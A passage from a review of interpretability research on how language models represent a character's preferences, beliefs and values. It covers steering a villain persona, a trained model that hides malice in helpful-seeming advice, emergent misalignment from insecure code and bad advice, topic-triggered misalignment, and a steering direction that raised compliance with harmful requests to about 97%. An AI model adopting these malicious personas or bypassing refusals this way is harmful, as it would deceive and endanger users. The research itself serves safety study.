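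In free conversation, the vector didn't separate what a character wants from how he sounds. Gilg and colleagues added it while Gemma answered open questions as Kross, and a judge's average score for evilness rose from 3.14 to 4.9. When Gemma answered as the Assistant, adding the same vector left the score near the bottom of the scale, at 1.02. So the vector strengthens whichever character is speaking rather than adding evil itself, but it also strengthens the character's voice. Asked about a meaningful life, the steered Kross sighed and chuckled before praising betrayal and slow downfall. If the vector had affected only his motives, it would have changed what he recommended without making him more theatrical.

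### How much is shared?

Probes also retain some of the preferences of the character they were trained on. Gilg and colleagues applied the probes from each of the six characters to the other five. On average across the 30 combinations, the predictions correlated at 0.43 with the preferences of the character Gemma was playing and at 0.67 with those of the character the probe was trained on. A probe trained on the strategist and applied to the slacker will therefore tend to match the strategist's preferences better than the slacker's.

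This bias could have helped show whether a single agent underlies all the characters. If there were such an agent and it resembled the Assistant, we would expect every probe's predictions to be biased towards the Assistant's preferences. The researchers did not find this. After they accounted for the two characters involved in each test, what remained of the predictions most resembled the mathematician's preferences, followed by the Assistant's, with two other characters close behind.

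The seven probes point in quite different directions, with an average cosine of only 0.09. This doesn't rule out a shared representation, because two probes can make the same predictions even when their cosine is zero. For example, if two entries in the activations always rise and fall together, one probe could put all its weight on the first and another could put all its weight on the second. Their directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), would be at right angles, but their predictions would be identical. Gilg and colleagues therefore rely more on how well the probes predict than on the angles between them.

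Even for one character, preference occupies more than one direction, so "one representation" is too simple a description of even the successful results. The researchers removed the preference vector from the recorded activations and trained a new probe on what was left. It predicted utilities for familiar topics almost as well as before but largely failed on unfamiliar ones, so most of what remained was probably specific to particular topics. Across other characters, however, this second direction tracked preferences nearly as well as the first (median correlation 0.55 versus 0.58). A third direction worked for characters with positive interests and mostly failed for those who inverted the usual preferences.

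The results are less clear when a character comes from training instead of a prompt. The researchers tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B that others had trained to be, for example, sarcastic, remorseful or poetic. A probe from the original model predicted every character's preferences better than the original model's utilities did, provided the researchers picked the best layer for each character. One version had learned to hide malice in advice that appears helpful, much like the exploitative doctor. Its preferences had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's, but 0.25 with the probe's predictions. No prompt mentioned this character's malice, so the wording of a prompt can't explain the result. Here too, though, the probe accounted for only about 6% of the variation.

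Gilg and colleagues found the opposite when they trained Qwen to be a sadist. The Assistant's probe predicted the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the Assistant's at 0.05. Both are close to zero, even though each probe worked well on its own character. The training may have created a partly separate set of preferences. Or Qwen may have enough capacity to keep its characters' preferences apart, while a smaller model like Gemma has to compress them into the same space.

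### Preference or obedience?

Prompts create most of the characters in these experiments. A prompt such as "You are Damien Kross" is also an instruction, so the vector might represent how well a task complies with the prompt rather than how much the character wants to do it. Gilg and colleagues respond to this objection in an appendix with several arguments, some stronger than others.

Their best argument that the vector doesn't stand for compliance comes from steering. Kross chose the harmless task when the researchers strengthened the vector on the part of the prompt describing that task. A compliance vector should have pushed him towards the harmful task wherever they applied it. The prompt experiments with conflicting preferences also count against compliance, since a character who loves mathematics and hates cheese can't obey both halves of the description when the task is a mathematical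 problem about cheese. Some of the trained Llama characters also passed the test with no character prompt to obey.

Other arguments are weaker. The researchers moved Kross's prompt to an earlier message and had the model acknowledge it before the choice, and steering worked nearly as well, but the prompt was still part of the conversation. They also note that the probe's training data contained no character prompts, but concede that this isn't evidence, because the Assistant's preferences might themselves correlate with a tendency to comply. Finally, steering also changes the Assistant's attitude, from suspicion of harmless requests at one extreme to disdain for dull ones at the other, and neither attitude is obedient.

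This is enough to reject the simple version of the objection. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out every explanation based on instructions or on how much a task stands out in its context. The second kind of explanation is harder to dismiss, because a signal meaning roughly "this is the task to do" would also follow the task that the researchers pushed, and would work under any character. Such a signal would control behavior without representing anyone's reasons.

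### Good, true and grammatical

The preference vector responds to statements as well as tasks. Gilg and colleagues gave the models true and false statements that both models could reliably tell apart, and the probe separated the two groups by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. When the prompt described a compulsive liar, the gap in Gemma reversed to −1.84. This could mean that the Assistant prefers truth and the liar prefers falsehood, or the vector might be a general signal of approval that preferences share with other judgements.

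Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found such a signal with a different method. They had Qwen 2.5 14B support or oppose statements about values, such as that abortion should be legal, and took the direction along which its activations varied most. A statement's position along this direction correlated with the model's verdict at 0.89. The model then judged whether words like "gain" and "loss" were positive or negative, and whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet. Positions along the original direction correlated at 0.96 with those along a direction for pleasant words, and at 0.995 with those along a direction for true statements about letters. The 0.995 is less surprising than it looks, because true and false statements form two well-separated groups, and positions along any two directions that separate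 them will correlate highly.

Steering along the direction gives stronger support. It changed which of two words the model preferred when one was positive and the other negative, but not when the words were "apple" and "banana". It also changed the model's answers to factual questions and the reasons it gave for them. For example, the model defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary by saying that "i" comes before "h". In smaller models, the direction matched the model's own answers better than the correct answers. Lu, Song and Wang therefore describe the direction as combining value with assent, and they found the same pattern in all eight models they tested.

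Some models confuse different kinds of goodness, which is a further sign of a general "good" signal. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 68 sentences that varied independently in how moral the action was and how many grammatical errors the sentence contained. People's ratings for morality and grammar correlated at just 0.05, compared with 0.58 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.33 for Gemma 2 9B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave −3.77 to an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water.

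Morality also influenced the models' estimates of value. In another set of sentences, the models estimated the value of a watch or clock that appeared in the background of a good or bad deed. Qwen's estimates correlated at 0.73 with people's moral ratings of the deeds and at only 0.24 with the actual prices. But grammar and price had little effect on the models' moral ratings.

When Cho and colleagues reversed the direction for morality in Qwen's activations, its judgements of grammar improved, and the correlation between its price estimates and the real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. So the model had separate information about grammar and price, but moral goodness had interfered with how it used that information. The conflation also isn't universal, since the ratings of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no more confusion between morality and grammar than people's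 did.

These findings support the idea of an evaluative signal that doesn't depend on topic, since a watch, a sentence and a good deed have little in common except that each can be good. They give less support to the idea that the signal is tied to a particular character's motives. When a model marks down the grammar of a cruel sentence, the sentence's content is affecting a judgement that should be about grammar alone.

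Cho and colleagues built a direction for grammaticality in an OpenAI embedding model by subtracting the embeddings of phrases like "poorly written" from those of phrases like "well written". Positions along it correlated at 0.68 with people's moral ratings and at 0.14 with their ratings of grammar. An embedding model that never plays a character can therefore have a general "good" signal, so finding one in a language model isn't enough to show that a character wants anything. It also makes it more impressive that Gemma's scores reversed under Kross when the encoder's did not.

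### Preferring without trying

If a utility measures a motive, a model should presumably work harder for an outcome with a high utility. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. They fitted utilities to each model's choices among outcomes such as policies or the number of lives saved in different countries. These utilities predicted 94% of new choices on average. Then they had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake compared the entry written for a high-ranked outcome with the one written for a low-ranked outcome.

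Judges chose the entries written for outcomes the models had ranked higher 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, however. Entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt directly told the models how important it was to perform well, and 61.2% when it called them "world-class" instead of "skilled". Outcomes sometimes mattered too, since entries for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

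The utilities in the study of Kross and the Assistant come from tasks that the model went on to carry out, so they are closer to conduct than rankings of hypothetical policies, which may be little more than stated opinions. Still, given Zhou and Ackerman's result, we shouldn't assume that whatever governs a choice also governs effort, persistence or honesty. Kross's preference for harmful tasks affects which task Gemma picks, but pairwise choices can't show whether it would also shape the advice he gives on a harmless task while sounding as pleasant as the Assistant.

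## Is an acted character represented like a trained one?

An actor can play a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Similarly, a prompt that tells a language model to be Damien Kross may change the model's words but leave the rest of its internal state mostly unchanged. Training could produce the same words by changing more of that state, in which case the prompted and trained characters would sound alike but be represented differently. The most careful tests of this idea so far concern what a model treats as true.

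### Does a model playing Darwin believe in the aether?

Physicists in Charles Darwin's time thought that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. A model playing Darwin will say the same, although it has learned that the aether doesn't exist. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether such a model also represents the claim as true.

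They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and 15 characters, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they had a language model write 120 false claims that the character would have believed and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin's first list includes the existence of the aether, and his second includes the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Since all the claims are false, a difference in how the tested model treats the two lists can't be due to their truth.

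The researchers created the characters in four ways:

1. A prompt described the character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
2. The conversation began with up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never named the character.
3. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, used 300 answers written in character.
4. Character training taught the model to prefer replies that followed a short constitution for the character, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself.

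For comparison, they also trained models on bad medical advice, which leads to emergent misalignment.

Role-play was convincing on the surface. When asked for details such as their name, birthplace and occupation, the prompted models answered in character 100% of the time and the fine-tuned ones 98%. To test how firmly the models held to the false claims, the researchers started a conversation in which the model had already made one, and the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a second test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were as follows.

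| Training | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 56% | 82% |

On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the fine-tuned characters stood by 17% of their false claims, compared with 42% for the character-trained ones and 43% for the model trained on bad advice. Characters that came only from a prompt or from biographical facts backed down more often than the fine-tuned ones. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between role-play and bad advice. Llama stood by 3% of Ada Lovelace's false claims after training on 7,049 answers in character as her, compared with 46% after training on the same number of examples of bad advice.

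Sturgeon and colleagues give an example in which the fine-tuned Darwin withdraws his claim about the aether, explaining that he is no physicist and shouldn't have spoken with such certainty. He still sounds like Darwin, though he no longer defends the claim. But the prompt described Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so backing down is also in character. The character's manner could therefore be affecting a test meant to measure belief. Manner can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned characters stood by 65% of the *true* claims that people of their era accepted, so the model's modern knowledge evidently still influences which claims they defend.

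The activations are mostly consistent with the conversations. The researchers trained a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements of fact, then rescaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Fine-tuning raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. Training on bad medical advice raised scores by 0.28 for unrelated claims that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible.

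Role-play tends to lower the probe's scores for all kinds of statements, but it lowers them less for a character's own false beliefs than for matched falsehoods. On Llama, part of this effect has little to do with the character. There, 32 encyclopaedia-style facts produced about two-fifths of the effect of 32 facts about the character's life, and facts about other characters produced about three-quarters. On Qwen, only the character's own biography produced the effect.

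Character training falls between role-play and bad advice, but its exact position depends on the measurement. On Llama, it raised the probe scores of the characters' false beliefs by 0.20 relative to the matched falsehoods, whereas fine-tuning changed this difference by −0.03. The researchers retrained these probes for each model because training can change which direction represents truth. The figure for character training was 0.04 with the original probe and 0.39 with the original direction and a new scale. The character-trained models also denied facts discovered after their character's era 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. This is better evidence of a changed outlook than the probe results alone, because it is a change in what the models say about the world.

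Standing by a claim isn't a pure measure of belief either. The models trained on bad advice also defended false claims with no moral content (the set includes "Paris is the capital city of Germany"), even though the probe's scores for these had barely moved. Yet Llama stood by only 35% of ordinary true claims after this training. It seems to have learned to defend falsehoods in general, which is different from adopting a consistent villain's view of the world.

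These tests all measure belief, and motives may not work the same way. A single record of the facts is useful to a network whichever character is speaking, since Paris is the capital of France for all of them. Characters want different things, so a fixed representation of what is worth wanting would be less useful. Gemma's preference vector did shift when a prompt introduced Kross. A model might therefore play a swindler without changing its estimate of whether a scan is medically necessary, while still representing ordering the scan as the attractive option.

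A second probe could distinguish, with 95% accuracy, false claims that a character would have believed from those he would have rejected. Its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. So the model can represent what people of an era believed without treating those beliefs as true, just as it can represent a described motive without that motive driving what the character does. However, some of the probe's accuracy may come from vocabulary specific to abandoned theories, such as "aether", and a text-encoder baseline would show how much.

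### Values with and without a prompt

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to motive by studying values. It compared the values a model expresses without being told to, which it called intrinsic, with those the model expresses because a prompt asks for them. It used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, which include benevolence, achievement, power and security.

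Han and colleagues had models, mainly Qwen 2.5 7B, answer 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots under two conditions, one with no further instruction and one with a prompt that assigned the model a value, such as stimulation, and defined it. Another language model sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. The researchers then used the same subtraction as for trait vectors to compute an intrinsic vector for each value from the unprompted condition and a prompted vector from the other.

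They also looked for the individual neurons responsible. A neuron here is a unit that adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations, multiplied by how strongly the unit responds to the input. The two vectors for a value define a plane, and they selected the neurons whose lists moved activations furthest within that plane, for example the top 15%. They called a neuron shared if it moved activations within 30 degrees of the main axis common to both vectors, and assigned it to the intrinsic or the prompted mechanism if it moved them within 30 degrees of the axis that distinguished the vectors.

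The two mechanisms partly overlapped. The vectors for the same value had a positive cosine in every layer, and some neurons were shared. To find what was distinctive about the intrinsic vector, v, the researchers removed the part that pointed along the prompted vector, p:

v′ = v − ((v · p) / |p|²) p

They did the same in reverse for the prompted vector, then steered Qwen with all four vectors. The table shows how much each vector raised the model's scores for the chosen value, averaged over the ten values and five languages.

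| Steering vector | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, prompted part removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, intrinsic part removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Removing the overlap weakened both vectors, so what they share matters for expressing a value. The vectors came from English text but also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they can't depend on particular English words. The shared directions placed the ten values roughly as Schwartz's theory does, in a circle with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The directions that distinguished the mechanisms did not arrange the values this way.

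Those differences had more to do with wording and obedience. When the researchers steered with the distinctive part of the intrinsic vector, 40% of the two-word sequences in the replies were distinct, compared with 20% for the distinctive part of the prompted vector. With the full prompted vector for achievement, Qwen kept using words such as "achievement", "growth" and "goals", while with the intrinsic one its frequent words included "work" and "project". A model that expresses the value unprompted is more likely to talk about getting things done than one told to value achievement, which talks about achievement itself.

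The subtraction doesn't neatly divide the vectors into a shared part that is the value and a leftover part that is style. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three coordinates stand for the value, varied wording and obedience, and that the intrinsic vector is (2, 1, 0) and the prompted one is (2, 0, 1). The formula turns the intrinsic vector into (0.4, 1, −0.8), which keeps some of the value and also pushes against obedience, as the original didn't. This may be one reason the leftover parts still had some effect. The prompted leftover did especially well on the questionnaire, perhaps because the items describe values in wording similar to that of the prompts.

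The vectors might also share information about topic. Replies that express achievement presumably answer more questions about careers than other replies do, with or without a prompt, and this would affect both vectors. A reply can also express a value that its speaker doesn't hold. The swindling doctor talks about his patients' welfare as much as the healer does, so a judge who sees only his words would classify him under benevolence. Han and colleagues tested steering on dilemmas that set one value against another, which is closer to a test of priorities, but there too a judge compared what the model wrote.

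### What a role-played character keeps of the Assistant

A model playing a character could replace the Assistant altogether or keep it and change only how it appears. To find out which, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of Gemma 3 4B into components they call features. The model replied to emotional messages as the Assistant and as four characters: Jamy, a janitor in a CD shop; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot; and Poppy, a dog. In a third setting, it wrote stories about people expressing emotions. There were 42,500 samples in all, each with a 50-token reply.

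The researchers kept only features that occurred often, differed between settings and had a consistent effect when used for steering. For features recorded at the boundary between the user's message and the reply, they also reworded the instructions, for example from "You are" to "Respond as", and discarded any features that disappeared, which makes the results less dependent on surface wording. At three of the model's 34 layers, the remaining features were distributed as follows.

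| Features | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that passed the filters | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Present in both the Assistant and role-play | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Present in both the Assistant and stories | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Present in the Assistant and all four characters | 24 | 20 | 9 |
| Tone, such as "gritty" or "childlike" | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concept, such as "dog" or "teacher" | 2 | 24 | 42 |
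| Bringing out the Assistant | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Role-played characters therefore have much more in common with the Assistant than characters in stories do. A role-played character and the Assistant start out alike and diverge in later layers, as features for tone and subject matter appear. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-played character keeps a core of the Assistant and adds its own content. They report the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B.

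The core is small, and much of it concerns manners. Some of its features make a character offer help, invite questions or comfort the user while keeping its identity. On average, these were active in 82% of the Assistant's samples and 57% of the role-played ones, but in at most 2.2% of the stories. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active at least 99.5% of the time for the Assistant and every character, including the robot and the dog. Another feature, which makes a character describe itself as artificial, was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the character.

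If these habits come from the Assistant's wish to help, role-play preserves part of the Assistant's motivation. But the swindling doctor also reassures patients, in order to sell them a scan. The features therefore show that Poppy has some of the Assistant's reassuring manner, but can't show whether Poppy shares its aims.

The contrast with stories is also less surprising given that a character in a story has no user to reassure, so the model has no occasion to offer help while writing one. The stories and the role-play also used different characters. A test in which the same janitor answers a user in one condition and speaks to another character in the second would show whether the core comes from role-play itself or just from conversation with a user.

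The study offers some evidence that a character's manner can change while its role stays the same. Certain features make the writing more vivid and theatrical, a state the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode. One of these features was active in 4.3% of the Assistant's samples but in at least 97.5% of those for stories and three of the four characters. When the researchers steered against this feature, an elven archivist who had been adjusting her spectacles and smoothing her velvet robe introduced herself as Lyra, the archivist, in the Assistant's plain style. The experiment didn't test whether she still wanted the same things.

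Jane was the exception, at 45%, and was also the character whose tone and concept features most resembled the Assistant's. This is consistent with the feature tracking a style of performance rather than role-play in general. The researchers found no feature that imposed only the Assistant's way of speaking, and they attribute that way of speaking to the absence of the immersive mode instead.

Four characters, none of them malicious, are a narrow basis for claims about role-play in general, and models with 4 and 8 billion parameters are small by current standards. The counts also depend on the filters. Between 40% and 72% of random directions, depending on the layer, had a consistent enough effect to pass the steering test, though none brought out the Assistant. Murugan's *Persona Subgraphs* used a different method and found that eight personas in the even smaller Gemma 2 2B shared only 21.3%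 of their features on average. The features specific to each persona were concentrated in layers 21 to 24. Both studies find that characters diverge mainly in later layers, but how large their common core is remains unclear.

### Why models can be bad at playing villains

Villains are a harder test of role-play, because their aims conflict with the Assistant's. Han and colleagues gave models harmful requests and prompts to play someone who would answer them, such as a notorious explosives expert. On one collection of requests, these prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B and 27.0% with Qwen 2.5 7B. On another, the rates were 23.8% and 52.4%. The explosives expert would presumably have answered, so Llama usually failed to play the part.

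One explanation is that the Assistant's values intrude on the performance, and another is that the models lack the skill to play a villain. These are hard to tell apart with a role-play benchmark that scores only how faithful a portrayal is, because a villain who keeps turning considerate gets a low score in both cases.

Han and colleagues' steering experiment is evidence for intrusion, at least for harmful requests. They subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each of the ten values, then averaged the results to get a direction for following the prompt that contained nothing specific to explosives or villainy. Steering along it raised the success rates on the first collection to 97.2% for Llama and 89.0% for Qwen. In other tests, the same kind of steering improved translations that had to use a particular grammatical gender, which the models could already do, but hardly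 helped with formatting tasks beyond their ability. So the models could probably already answer the harmful requests, and something had been preventing them from doing so.

Steering along the Assistant Axis also favours intrusion. Anthropic's *assistant axis* reports that pushing models towards the Assistant made them more resistant to role-play prompts. Danilov and colleagues also ran a small pilot with longer conversations, in which Llama gradually drifted into the immersive style. In three of these dialogues it still repeated the Assistant's safety refusals, so it kept at least one of the Assistant's priorities after its style had changed.

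But giving a harmful answer is only a small part of playing a villain. A model could give bomb-making instructions in the Assistant's friendliest voice and still count as a success in Han and colleagues' test. To play a convincing manipulator, a model has to conceal an aim over many turns, remember which lies it has told in character, and sound sincere throughout. A model that can't do this may fall back on sneering and threats, which are easier to write. This may partly explain Kross's theatrical manner.

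The explanations make different predictions. If the problem is a lack of skill, models should also struggle with a kind character who has to keep a complicated secret, such as a friend planning a surprise party, and they should be no better at playing villains before post-training than after. If the Assistant's values intrude, models should play the friend easily but struggle with a swindler, even when both parts require the same amount of deception. How often the Assistant intrudes also varies a lot, since the prompts for harmful characters in the Assistant Axis experiments usually succeeded.

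## When training changes a character's conduct, does everything else change with it?

In 2025, Jan Betley and others trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). This emergent misalignment, mentioned earlier, offers a test of whether training can change what a character wants separately from how it sounds. The training text was Python code and the new behaviour mostly wasn't, so more than topic and vocabulary must have spread from one to the other.

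### Insecure code and its controls

Wang and colleagues describe the training set, which paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Betley and others also made two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control set produced broad misalignment in the original tests.

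The secure-code control shows that writing Python doesn't cause the change. In the educational control, mentioned earlier, the user explicitly requests insecure code, so writing it no longer suggests malice.

Costa and Vicente repeated the experiment with secure and insecure code on four models. They asked each version eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers' alignment from 0 to 100.

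| Model | Before this training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code lowered the score in every model. But training on secure code lowered Qwen3's score too, by 11 points, about a third of the drop from insecure code, so some of the damage probably comes from training on code of any kind. A model can also pick up the format of its training data. Costa and Vicente left out a fifth model, DeepSeek V3.1, because after training on either kind of code it answered most of the open-ended questions with code.

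The effect also occurs outside programming. Wang and colleagues wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and trained GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers caused a similar degree of misalignment in every field, while training on correct answers caused none. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme to someone who needed money quickly.

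Results from reinforcement learning make it less likely that the models were copying a villain's turns of phrase from the training answers, because this method trains a model on its own answers and gives it only a score for each. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, it also became broadly misaligned in many of the fields they tried. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on another identity, such as a "bad boy persona".

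### The toxic persona

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million components. They measured how active each component was on the test questions before and after training, took the 1,000 whose activity had increased the most, and steered the model with each one. Ten had a strong effect, causing misalignment when added to the original model and reducing it when subtracted from the misaligned versions.

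The most effective of the ten, called the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in its activity perfectly distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity also rose substantially when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the models trained on those answers still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

However, the toxic persona probably doesn't represent a motive alone, because steering with it changes the model's manner as well as its aims, making it sound like a comically evil character. Several of the other nine components respond to sarcasm. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar components in four open models, and steering with a single one raised the rate of misaligned answers to as high as 62%. They searched a million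 web documents for the text most responsible for these components and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. A model that learns about malice from such stories will probably also learn how villains talk.

But these traits don't always change together. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a component for satire did lead to factual errors. The tone of the training answers also affected the tone of the resulting character. Some of the incorrect training answers were cartoonish, such as telling people never to see a doctor, and others hid the error among technical details. Training on the subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment but fewer satirical or absurd replies. It also activated a component for understatement, while training on the obvious errors activated one for sarcasm in fiction.

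This is the closest the study comes to varying a character's manner while leaving its aims much the same. The evidence is thin because the comparison of satirical replies used only one training run per dataset. The grader also counted satire as incoherent, and the researchers replaced incoherent replies before scoring misalignment. This could have affected the comparison between the two kinds of error.

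Retraining a misaligned model showed more clearly that the Assistant's general conduct can be restored without fully correcting a specific habit. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on insecure code and briefly retrained it on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. But at the end of this training, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

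### Why the lesson is broad

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Anna Soligo and others, 2026) addresses why a model trained to write insecure code changes in other ways too, though in principle it need not. According to Costa and Vicente's summary, the paper suggests that training can reach broad misalignment more easily than a failure confined to one area. If the network already represents malicious characters, training only has to make them more likely. For the model to give bad advice only about medicine, training must also teach it to detect medical questions and limit the change to them.

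The broad change can involve few parameters. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others, who produced emergent misalignment with the simplest possible kind of adapter on just one of the network's weight matrices. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes an attempt to find a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule for one dataset. None of the strong runs fitted the training data as well while remaining better aligned elsewhere. One such search can't rule out a narrow solution, but it suggests that ordinary training seldom finds one.

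Models learn a narrower lesson when the training data penalise the broad one. Dubiński and colleagues wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After they trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% fish dishes, it gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user's complaint about boredom was set on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry.

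The harm was therefore limited by topic, not by type of behaviour. In conversations about the sea, the model would do kinds of harm that no recipe had demonstrated. In terms of the invented example with three coordinates, training had made motive depend on topic rather than simply moving the motive coordinate, so changing the subject now risked changing what the character wanted.

Mixing ordinary chat data into insecure-code training has a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on such mixtures. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) told it to write its answers to the same questions as Python strings, the rate was 25.0%, so the formatting instruction had brought back the harmful character.

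### Wrong answers or a bad character?

Someone who tells a patient with chest pain to stay at home may be malicious or merely mistaken. The incorrect advice in these datasets is consistent with both malice and error, so it isn't obvious which of them a model learns from. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared incorrect advice with answers that openly express a disposition. They had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and cars as an evil assistant, a sycophantic one, and one that confidently makes things up. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on these answers.

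Training on evil answers made both models much more misaligned but left their scores on a broad test of knowledge about the same. Training on incorrect advice had almost no effect on misalignment but lowered the models' scores in every group of subjects on that test. All three dispositions also appeared on topics outside the field used for training, though evil appeared less strongly than the other two.

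Su and colleagues conclude that training changes a latent variable they call character, an internal setting that affects behaviour across many tasks. If they are right, training can change a character's disposition without changing the model's knowledge, and vice versa. This would separate motive from competence, but not from manner.

Incorrect advice had no effect, which is puzzling because the same kind of data clearly misaligned GPT-4o. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Turner and others report 40% misalignment from narrow bad advice in models with as few as 14 billion parameters. Differences in training or grading may be responsible.

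A bigger problem for separability is that the instructions to GPT-5 called for "overt malice", so the motive behind the evil answers was obvious from their tone and vocabulary. This was not true of the incorrect advice. Su and colleagues kept the questions the same, which rules out topic as an explanation for the difference, but manner could still explain it. A better comparison would train one model on harmful advice in a kindly professional voice and another on good advice in a sneering one. If character is the right variable and it mostly concerns aims, the harmful advice should do more damage despite its kindly tone.

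The internal evidence has the same weakness. Models trained on answers that moved activations further along the "evil" vector gave more evil replies afterwards, but that vector combines malice with sneering. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that their measurements are correlational. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses several such accounts and distinguishes a description that fits a misaligned model from a cause that can be kept out of one. So far, "character" in this sense is mostly a description.

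### The same answers under different prompts

Inoculation prompting is the closest thing to a controlled test, because it keeps the training answers fixed and changes only what they imply about the speaker. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add a short system prompt to every training example, asking for the trait they don't want the model to learn. They remove the prompt when they test the model.

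They first tried this on two traits that have nothing to do with motive. They rewrote the answers to simple mathematics problems so that all were in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still replied in English. When it said "You always capitalize your responses", the model learned to reply in Spanish but not in capitals. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) reports a similar experiment with playfulness and brevity. The model kept nearly all the playfulness it would otherwise have learned and almost none of the brevity. When two traits always occur together in training, a prompt that asks for one can thus keep the model from learning that trait while it still learns the other.

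The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". In ordinary conversation, these models were far less misaligned than models trained without the prompt. They still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed, so they had learned the narrow conduct while largely avoiding the character that usually comes with it.

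Tan and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the prompt mattered, using four versions with the same insecure code:

| Prompt during training | Prevented broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Calls the model a malicious, evil assistant | Yes |
| Says that the model writes code that often has a subtle error, and is otherwise helpful and honest | Yes |
| Says that the model writes code and that users often ask for it, and is otherwise helpful and honest | No |
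| Contains only a meaningless trigger word | No |

The two middle prompts are similar in topic, length and style, but only one mentions the flaw, and only that one prevented the misalignment. Adding a prompt is therefore not enough to prevent it, even if the prompt superficially resembles the training data.

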